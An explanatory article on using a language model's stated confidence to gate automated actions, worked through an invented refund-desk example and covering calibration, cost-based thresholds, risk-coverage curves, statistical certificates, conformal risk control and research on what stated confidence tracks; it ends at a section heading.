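# Stated confidence as a control signal in automated pipelines that no human reads

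## What is a confidence gate?

A confidence gate is a software rule that compares a confidence value with a threshold to choose the next action. Engineers build these gates around large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, because these models give some wrong answers that are as fluent as their right ones. The idea predates chatbots. Machine-learning researchers call it selective prediction, in which a classifier can make fewer errors on the cases it answers by declining low-confidence ones. With language models, though, the model often writes its own confidence value, and another program often reads it.

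Take an invented refund desk. A customer writes to an online shop that a $40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Software puts the message, the order record and the shop's refund policy into a prompt, and instructs the model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can pick apart. The model returns this:

```
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "justification": "Item arrived damaged; order is inside the 30-day window.",
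  "confidence": 92
}
```

A line of code then pays the refund if the decision is "approve" and the confidence is at least 90. Here the confidence is 92, so the code pays it. The justification goes into a log that nobody opens.

Suppose the justification had been "the record shows no delivery date, so the 30-day window is a guess", and the stated confidence had again been 92. The pipeline would still have issued the refund. A human clerk would probably have stopped at that sentence, but the code checks only the number, so doubt has no effect unless it lowers the number.

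When the number is below 90, the code can retry, escalate or abstain. A retry might include more of the order history in the prompt, but a loop that runs until the number reaches 90 will often get there eventually, whether or not the answer has improved. Escalating means passing the case to a stronger model, a further check or a person. If a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one handles the cases it escalates, the system is a cascade. If the code abstains, it issues no refund. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, describe the choice as one between routing the question to another expert and falling back on a safe default. At a refund desk, that default is safe for the seller but leaves the customer with a cracked kettle.

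Confidence can also serve as a weight. If the shop runs the model five times and takes a vote among the answers, the code can weight each vote by its confidence instead of counting them all equally. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. It weights each line of reasoning by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length.

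Confidence is rarely the only thing worth gating on. In an interview published by the IEEE Computer Society, Debnath lists low-confidence outputs as a trigger for human intervention, along with cost thresholds and contact with sensitive resources. Debnath also says that irreversible actions, including financial transactions, typically benefit from human oversight. By that advice, the refund desk probably should not be fully automated, at least for large sums.

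### Where the number comes from

The 92 is stated confidence, the model's report, in a number or in words, of how likely its answer is to be correct. The model generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it does the justification. The shop could have used other signals.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens rather than from the text it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software with access to those probabilities can look up the one for "approve", say 0.97. This is simple for a one-word label. For a longer answer, the software has to combine many probabilities into one score, and the obvious ways of doing so make the score depend heavily on the answer's length.

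Agreement between repeated samples needs no such access. The code runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and measures the share of runs that return the most common decision. Alternatively, a separate verifier, such as a second model or a scorer trained for the job, can grade the decision.

An output can also imply certainty without stating it. If the JSON has no confidence field, the next program still receives "approve" and makes the payment. The consumer (whatever receives the output and acts on it) treats a completed field as settled, which has the same effect as a confidence gate that lets every output through.

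Providers limit access to token probabilities, which otherwise seem a natural confidence signal because the model computes them anyway. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI stopped providing them with its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided them, and Google returns only the twenty most likely tokens. Some developers have run into this mid-project. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes having to remove the request for token probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini, and asks for another way to score confidence. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash.

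*LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that still return token probabilities (for OpenAI, presumably with its older models), and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all the probabilities. According to O'Reilly, providers hide them to hinder distillation, which means training a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. The imitating model learns less from each copied answer when the probabilities are missing.

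Resampling works through any interface, but it uses more tokens. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared each method's token use with that of a bare label on four text-classification datasets. Token probability added no tokens, stated confidence used 1.7 times as many as the baseline, and agreement among four samples used 4.0 times as many. When the model reasoned at length before answering, stated confidence used only 1.2 to 1.3 times the baseline, while four samples still used about four times. So a developer on a commercial interface who wants a confidence number for every request, at little extra cost, ends up asking the model for one.

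### What a gate needs from the number

Suppose someone at the shop audits ten decisions.

| Request | Stated confidence | Decision correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | yes |
| 2 | 95 | yes |
| 3 | 95 | yes |
| 4 | 95 | yes |
| 5 | 95 | no |
| 6 | 80 | yes |
| 7 | 80 | yes |
| 8 | 80 | no |
| 9 | 60 | yes |
| 10 | 60 | no |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. At 95, the model got four out of five answers right, or 80%, so its confidence was 15 points too high. At 80 it got two out of three right, a gap of about 13 points, and at 60 it got one out of two, a gap of 10. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group: 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.5 points, which papers usually write as 0.135.

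Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct decision gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Seven correct and three wrong decisions make 21 pairs. The correct decision has higher confidence in 10 of them, the two tie in 7, and the wrong decision has higher confidence in 4. AUROC is therefore 13.5 / 21, or 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

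One of these properties can easily change without the other. Subtracting 13 from every number in the table lowers ECE from 13.5 points to 1.7, but AUROC stays at 0.64 because the order of the answers doesn't change. If its threshold were also lowered by 13, a gate would pay the same refunds as before, including the wrong ones.

The extreme case is a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong decisions all get the same score. With a threshold of 85, the shop automatically pays every refund the model approves, even though one in ten of the model's decisions is wrong. With a threshold of 95, it pays none automatically. The shop can use the score to judge the model's overall accuracy before automating refunds, but a gate can't use it to tell which decisions are more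 likely to be wrong. By contrast, a model that gives 51 whenever it is right and 50 whenever it is wrong is very badly calibrated, but a threshold of 51 would let through all of its right decisions and none of its wrong ones.

Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems, though less sharply. Zhang and colleagues note that methods with good overall calibration often distinguish poorly between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning on a single question. In Princeton University's key findings on agent reliability, calibration improved noticeably but discrimination improved little, even though discrimination matters more for a gate.

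With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Merdjanovska and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66 for stated confidence, 0.62 for token probability and 0.57 for agreement among four samples. Stated confidence is easy to obtain and also had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.235. But an AUROC of 0.66 means it separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as in the audit table above, where a gate at 90 pays five refunds automatically and gets one of them wrong.

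The ranking is not settled either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons that point in different directions: Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement among samples. Its own result is that the better-looking signal can change with the way the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. (What a stated number tracks inside the model is a further question; *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found it less discriminating than calibrated confidence, though it still helped to predict when models abstained.)

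Another weakness of stated confidence is that models use very few distinct numbers, which neither ECE nor AUROC makes obvious. On a set of 872 film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B produced only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues show that rejecting 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but an operator who wanted 98% had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold gave a rejection rate in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet bunched its numbers in the same way.

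Their remedy is to weight each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model writes "95" but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8. The tens then contribute 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 instead of 90, and with the 5 certain, the confidence becomes 93. This increased the number of distinct values per dataset from at most a dozen to at least 630, and lowered the share of film-review answers rejected at 98% accuracy to 28.1%. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit is finer control over the threshold. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't help when a pipeline asks the model for its confidence because those probabilities are unavailable.

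### Confidence as a control signal

The refund gate is one instance of a general pattern. *Confidence as Control* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on confidence, describes them all as the same chain. A signal κ(u; ξ) scores a unit u in a state ξ, an optional transformation T converts the score, a policy δ uses the result to choose an action a, and the action changes the state for whatever comes next.

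At the refund desk, the state is the customer's message, the order record and the text of the refund policy. The unit is the decision, and the signal is 92. The shop's code applies no transformation, but it could. If past audits showed that decisions at 92 were right 80% of the time, the code could replace 92 with 80 before comparing it with the threshold. The policy is the comparison with 90, and the right threshold depends on what a wrong refund costs relative to a needless review. The action is the payment, and in the new state the shop has $40 less.

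Splitting the chain this way helps with diagnosis. A transformation can correct confidence scores that are consistently too high. But if right and wrong answers get the same score, neither a transformation nor a better policy can tell them apart without other information.

The survey uses "confidence" for any reliability-related score that changes what a system does next. It acknowledges that these scores do not all estimate the same quantity and calls them "not obviously commensurate". Suppose the shop has four readings of 0.9 for the kettle. The stated confidence is the model's report about its own answer. The token probability is the chance the model gave to the word "approve" at that point in the text. The agreement score means that nine runs in ten gave the same answer, and the verifier's score is a second system's grade. If the model misreads the 30-day rule, it may well do so on every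 run, in which case all the runs will agree and the refund will still be wrong. A router that picks a model before any answer exists produces another kind of score, which can only estimate how well a model suits the question.

Swapping one of these signals for another therefore creates a different gate, even if the threshold stays at 90 and the line of code is the same.

### How often software acts unattended

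The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed its readers and panel members on a related question in July and August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% of July respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous AI agents either allowed certain changes to live systems on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing such changes for specific low-risk cases and 24% working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

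The size of the drop is uncertain because both samples were self-selected, August's had only 140 respondents, and the two waves surveyed different people. Part of the drop could come from a different mix of respondents, although the figure also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Even at the lower figure, more than half of the agent-deploying organisations in the sample let agents act unattended or plan to.

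These figures cover automated evaluations in general, a much wider category than stated confidence, and don't show how many pipelines depend on a number like the 92. But they give some idea of how far passing an automated check can be trusted. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% reported that, at least once in the previous twelve months, an agent or language-model feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers saw.

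## Where should the threshold be set?

The refund desk pays when the stated confidence is at least 90, but nothing so far explains why the threshold should be 90 rather than 80 or 99. The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation in the 1950s on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. A machine that must always answer will sometimes read a smudged 4 as a 9, so Chow let it reject characters and worked out when it should. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints his original 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

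### A threshold from costs

Chow starts by giving every outcome a cost. For each possible decision, including rejection, the machine works out the expected cost given the signal it has received, and takes the cheapest. Different errors can have different costs, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. If all errors cost the same, though, and so do all rejections and all correct readings, the rule shrinks to a single comparison. The machine accepts the most probable character if its probability is at least

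(cost of error − cost of rejection) / (cost of error − cost of correct reading).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, acting on it earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. That is at least zero when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 9 it is 0.9, and with λ = 99 it is 0.99. So the refund desk's 90 is right if a wrong refund does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Whoever typed 90 into the code probably had no such ratio in mind. (Some developers put the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain; whether models obey is a separate question.)

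Most businesses would rather have someone check a doubtful refund than drop it. Let L be the cost of an error, r the cost of a review, and e the reviewer's own error rate. Acting on the model's answer costs (1 − p)L on average. Escalating costs r for the review plus eL for the reviewer's mistakes. The code should therefore act when

(1 − p)L ≤ r + eL, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − r/L − e.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50, the price of the kettle plus fees, and a review costs $2. If the reviewer is always right, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. If the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, a review costs $3 on average, including those errors, and the threshold drops to 0.94.

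The threshold depends on L, so a shop that sells products at different prices shouldn't use the same threshold for all of them. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.80 for a $10 mistake and 0.998 for a $900 mistake. The code can calculate it for each request from the order value. The reviewer's error rate, e, also sets a ceiling. If e is 0.02, the threshold stays below 0.98 however expensive the mistake, because above that point the model is more reliable than the reviewer. e must be measured on the cases the gate escalates. Those are likely to be harder than average, so an error rate measured on ordinary requests will probably be too low.

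### What a wrong number costs

All of this treats p as the true probability that the answer is correct. The code only has the stated confidence.

Suppose decisions with a stated confidence of 0.96 are right only 80% of the time. The code calculates the expected cost of acting as 0.04 × $50 = $2, the same as the cost of a review, so it acts. The true expected cost is 0.20 × $50 = $10, so the shop loses $8 on average on each such request compared with sending it to a perfect reviewer.

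With these costs, underconfidence is cheaper than overconfidence, because it can waste at most the $2 review fee on a decision, while overconfidence can lose up to $48. For example, if decisions stated at 0.90 are right 99% of the time, the shop pays $2 for a review that saves it 50 cents on average.

Calibration errors matter here only if they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 are right 97% of the time, a gate set at 0.96 still correctly lets them through. But average accuracy can hide differences between kinds of request. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.96 might be right 99% of the time for damaged goods and 85% of the time for late returns. Correcting the average won't fix that, so separate thresholds would work better than a single one.

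### Escalating and abstaining

A system that can both escalate and abstain usually needs two thresholds, because some answers are too unlikely to be right to be worth checking. Suppose a correct refund earns the shop $10 in goodwill, a wrong one costs it $50, and abstaining earns nothing. Suppose also that a perfect reviewer charges $2 a case to confirm or block the model's proposed refund. If p is the probability that the refund is correct, reviewing earns $10p − $2 on average, which beats abstaining when p is above 0.20. Acting without review does at least as well as reviewing when p is at least 0.96. So the code should abstain below 0.20, escalate between 0.20 and 0.96, and act from 0.96 up.

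As reviews get more expensive, the middle band narrows from both sides. At $8.33 a review it disappears, leaving one threshold at 50/60, or about 0.83, which is Chow's rule again with λ = 5.

The lower threshold exists only because a review is worth less when the proposed answer is probably wrong. If the reviewer instead solves every case from scratch, equally well whatever the model's confidence, a review is always worth the same. Escalating then either always beats abstaining or never does, so one threshold is enough. A stronger model in a cascade probably falls between these two cases, since questions that are hard for the weaker model tend to be hard for the stronger one too.

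### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can say what an error costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of setting a price on a car's autopilot disengaging. The alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate for the automated cases (the selective risk) and automate as large a share of cases (the coverage) as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

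Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The audit of ten refund decisions in the previous section gives three possible gates:

| Threshold | Decisions acted on | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 80 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

These points form a risk-coverage curve when plotted with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. The right-hand end, at 100% coverage, is the model with no gate. Raising the threshold moves the gate left along the curve, and risk falls if the confidence is informative. With perfect discrimination, risk would drop from 30% to zero by 70% coverage, because the gate would remove all three wrong decisions first. If the confidence were useless, risk would stay at about 30%. The audited curve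 falls only to 20%, so no threshold will give the shop a 10% error rate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which parts of it are achievable. They studied an idealised setting in which some rule in a known family classifies every case correctly, and the learner has to find it from examples. If the family is finite, the learner can guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the rules that fit the examples agree, and it can still answer a growing share of cases as it sees more examples. For infinite families, the guarantee can be worthless. They prove that even with linear classifiers, a learner that guarantees zero errors has to reject every case under some distributions. Real tasks are noisier than this setting, so a gate that must allow no errors may well have to reject everything.

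Chow's 1970 paper explains the curve's usual shape. Suppose the probabilities are correct and the machine rejects every case below 1 − t. Cases right at the threshold are then wrong with probability t, so rejecting a few more removes errors at that rate. The first rejections remove the most errors per case, and later ones remove fewer because t falls as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.96, sending another hundred borderline cases to review catches about four errors. The shop would spend $200 on those reviews to avoid $200 in errors, which is why it should set the threshold there.

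The same paper shows that if the probabilities are correct, the error rate can be computed without checking any answers, by adding up the remaining doubt on the accepted cases. This went wrong in the refund audit, where all five decisions accepted at the top threshold had a confidence of 95. That predicts a 5% error rate, but one of the five was wrong. In a 1972 paper in the same volume, Fukunaga and Kessell found that the method underestimates errors even for ordinary statistical classifiers when their parameters are estimated from data.

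Another of Chow's examples applies to the tied confidence scores that language models produce. Two classes overlap, and every case in the overlap is equally doubtful. The machine can reject all of these cases, which are three-eighths of the total, and make no errors, or reject none and get one-eighth of all cases wrong. No threshold gives a result in between, but rejecting a random share of the tied cases does. The operator in Merdjanovska and colleagues' film-review test, who had to reject 39.7% of answers to reach 98% accuracy, could likewise have rejected a random share of the last tied group instead of all of it. This method doesn't require token probabilities, though a finer confidence score would be better if available.

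The curve also depends on the confidence signal, even when the answers stay the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two signals for one image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One was the classifier's highest output probability, and the other was how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% using the highest probability and more than 20% using the variation.

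### How many cases must someone check?

A curve drawn from ten audited decisions is mostly noise. To promise an error rate, the shop needs to know how far the true rate could exceed the one measured in the audit.

The Clopper-Pearson bound answers this exactly. Suppose the gate accepted n checked cases and k of them were wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. If the true rate were any higher, so good an audit would be a less than one-in-twenty fluke. With no errors at all, the condition is

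(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05.

For b = 0.01 this gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the shop needs 299 accepted cases with no errors before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the gate's error rate is at most 1%. If one case is wrong, it needs 473 in total. Only accepted cases count, so if the gate has 50% coverage, the shop needs about 600 checked requests to get 299.

The calculation also assumes that the shop fixed its threshold before looking at the results. If it tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, it has had twenty chances to pass by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% by twenty, which raises the requirement from 299 error-free cases to 597.

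Geifman and El-Yaniv keep this penalty small by repeatedly halving the range they search for the threshold. With 5,000 labelled images, their algorithm tests only 13 thresholds. They applied it to an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The gate accepted 78.6% of fresh test images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the gate accepted only 21.3% of images with a 2% target. The error rate on fresh images stayed within the computed bound in every test they report.

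### Recalibration and certificates for language models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies these ideas to stated confidence in eleven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving a letter and a whole-number confidence for each question. The sets were ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point to a wrong answer. Each of the 22 pairs of model and task had 200 questions for setting the gate and several hundred more for testing it.

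In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct answer was always listed first, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shuffling the options lowered that strategy's score to 24.8%.

Subtracting 13 from every number in the refund audit improved ECE but not AUROC. More generally, the first theoretical result shows that any strictly monotone recalibration, meaning one that keeps the numbers in the same order, leaves both AUROC and the whole risk-coverage curve unchanged. At the refund desk, recalibration would turn the misleading 0.96 into 0.80, so the code would send those requests to review, avoiding the $8 loss on each. But any error caught this way could also be caught by changing the threshold on the raw numbers.

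Some recalibration methods can't always make stated confidence match accuracy. Temperature scaling converts a confidence c to its log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides by a constant T and converts back. A confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.55 with T = 10 and 0.505 with T = 100, and it stays above 0.5 however large T is. So if a model always states more than 50% but is usually wrong, no temperature can calibrate it, and its ECE will be more than 0.5 minus its accuracy. The smallest Qwen model got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so its ECE had to stay above 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. In eight of the 22 pairs, the search for a temperature reached its upper limit.

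Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which is enough to push confidence values below one half. For the smallest Gemma model on ARC, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance. The corrected values show that the model is wrong about three times in four, but give almost no indication of which answers are wrong. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the data, did about as well on ECE. But it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence values into about five, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from, so Shen used Platt scaling for the gates.

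Stated confidence was weak throughout at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The largest models reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 at best, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 89.2% of ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every pair. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

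Shen then used the Clopper-Pearson bound, corrected for the choice of threshold, to issue certificates. A pair gets one if some threshold keeps the bound within the risk budget. With a budget of 20%, three of the 22 pairs qualified:

| Certified pair | Coverage | Error rate without a gate | Error rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 93.3% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
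| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 21.5% | 14.2% |

The gate has almost no effect in the first row. The certificate there mostly shows that the model is good at grade-school science, which the shop could have established without asking for confidence. The stated confidence makes a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where using it as a gate removes more than half the coverage.

With a budget of 10%, no pair qualified. The larger Qwen model may well have been good enough on ARC, where its error rate was only about 8%, but 200 questions were too few to prove it. With 200 questions and a single threshold fixed in advance, a model can make at most 12 mistakes (6%) and still get a bound under 10%. With twenty thresholds to choose from, the limit falls to eight mistakes (4%).

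Shen also tested what happens when a threshold moves between tasks. The thresholds chosen on ARC to meet a 20% budget all broke it on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Error rate | Error rate after recalibration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
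| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | no answers accepted |

Recalibrating with a separate temperature for each task nearly made the gate work for Gemma3-12B, though coverage fell to 34.8%. It didn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose error rate was slightly higher with the gate than the 49.3% it had without one. A threshold tuned on one task, such as damaged kettles, therefore needs a new audit before it is used on another, such as late returns.

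These models are small and, by late 2026, old, and the questions are all multiple choice, so we can infer little from the AUROC figures about what the strongest current models can do on open-ended work. The results on recalibration and the sample sizes hold for any model. Whatever the model, a gate also needs a rule for replies without a usable confidence. The smallest Llama model gave one only 71.6% of the time. Shen automatically escalates replies that the software can't read.

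### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee, which needs fewer checked cases but promises less. For the refund desk, count a loss of 1 whenever the code pays a refund it shouldn't, and 0 otherwise. Given n checked requests, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong payments + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

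where α is the target. With 999 checked requests and a target of 1%, the gate can make at most nine wrong payments in the calibration set. The chance of a wrong payment on the next request is then at most 1%. With no wrong payments, 99 checked requests are enough.

This is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a worse gate, a risk that a Clopper-Pearson certificate would limit to 5%. The 1% is also a share of all requests, including those the gate doesn't pay, so a gate that pays only one request in ten could get a tenth of its payments wrong and still meet the target.

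The shop would probably rather control selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, but the original method doesn't cover it. The proof assumes the loss never rises as the threshold goes up, and selective risk can rise. Suppose two answers have a confidence of 99, one of them wrong, and eight have a confidence of 90, all of them right. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 increases the selective risk from 10% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise like this.

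*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to selective risk, but the guaranteed error rate is higher than the target. The gap depends on how many places in the confidence ranking the threshold moves when one case is left out of the calibration set. With a 5% target, 999 cases and an average worst-case move of five places, the guaranteed error rate is about 6%. The proof assumes that no two confidence values are equal, which is clearly false of stated confidence, so the code would have to break ties at random first. For bounded losses in general, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a gap that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of checked cases and disappears when the loss is monotone.

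Like the certificates, all these guarantees assume that later cases resemble the ones someone checked. The conformal method requires exchangeability, meaning that the checked cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical settings may violate this assumption. It would fail at the refund desk if the company added a product line, revised its returns policy or had a Christmas rush, or if customers learned which complaints get paid.

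Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for data that change, but it adds up the differences between the new case and every checked case. With 999 checked cases, a difference of 0.001 from each raises the guaranteed limit from 1% to about 101%. So small a change may do little damage, but a limit above 100% rules nothing out. They also show that the shop can reweight its checked cases if it knows how the mix of requests has changed, for example if damage claims have doubled. This works only if the model is as reliable as before on each kind of request. If the provider replaces the model, the shop has to start checking again.

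## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

The thresholds in the previous section assume that the model's stated confidence estimates the chance that its answer is right. If it mainly reflects something else, recalibration can't help much.

### Confidence and commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a test from rodent experiments for use on language models. In the rodent experiments, the animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves and starts a new trial. Leaving suggests that it doubts its choice.

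In the first phase, the language model answers a question. In a separate call, it receives the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase don't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model receives the question and its answer again and decides whether to give that answer to an imaginary user or abstain. The prompt for this decision includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

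Each question therefore yields a confidence rating, a right or wrong answer, and a decision. AUROC can measure how well the rating predicts correctness, as before, but also how well it predicts the decision. The AUROC for the decision is the chance that a random answer the model committed to had a higher rating than a random one it withheld. Kumaran subtracts the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the decision and calls the result the decision-truth gap. If a rating predicts decisions with an AUROC of 0.75 and correctness with 0.60, the gap is 0.15.

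GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B answered short four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, without reasoning first. This gave eight pairs of model and test. For comparison, Kumaran also computed token-probability confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the options.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
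|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers.)

So a high rating was a fairly good sign that the model would keep its answer, but a much weaker sign that the answer was right. Token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict correctness, the unique contribution of the stated ratings was typically only about 2% of the explained variance. A gate with access to the token probability of a one-word answer would gain very little from also using these models' stated confidence.

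Merdjanovska and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen3-32B on text classification, though by a smaller margin, so token probability isn't the better signal everywhere.

### Could an honest estimate produce the same gap?

A sceptic could say that the gap proves very little. The model might roughly estimate how likely it is to be right, report that estimate, and abstain whenever it falls below some threshold. The stated confidence would then reflect only the model's estimate of its correctness, but would still predict whether it abstains better than whether it is right.

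Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90 and gets 90 of them right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 60 and gets 60 right. It commits to every answer at 90 and withholds every answer at 60. Confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many of the answers at 60 are right and some at 90 are wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.30, larger than any in the table.

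Kumaran accepts this point and tries to separate the two explanations with a second analysis. For each model and test, the analysis fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence. The residual is how far the actual rating lies above or below that line. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict nothing. If the rating also contains a separate tendency to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

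The residual of the worded ratings predicted the decision in all eight pairs, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. With the subtraction reversed, the residual of token-probability confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). The result for stated confidence also held when Kumaran controlled for question difficulty, and the gap remained under a neutral prompt without the warning.

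However, this test can't easily distinguish a readiness to commit from a wrong self-assessment that the model acts on. Suppose the model's estimate of its chance of being right is off by a random amount on each question, and the model uses that estimate for both the rating and the decision. Subtracting the token-probability part leaves the error in the rating, where it will predict the decision without predicting correctness, which is the pattern in the data. The analysis does rule out noise that enters only when the model writes down its rating.

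Kumaran's best reply is that the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 in several pairs. In those pairs, answers with unexpectedly low ratings were withheld more often but were slightly more often right, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. But the average AUROC was 0.47, close to chance. The rating and the decision may also agree partly because their prompts are similar and both show the model its own answer.

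Which explanation is right matters less for a gate, because under both, stated confidence includes a component that is almost unrelated to correctness but still counts toward the threshold. Averaging several ratings probably won't remove this component. The residual from one call predicted a decision in another, so it can't just be random variation between calls.

### Reasoning models and steering

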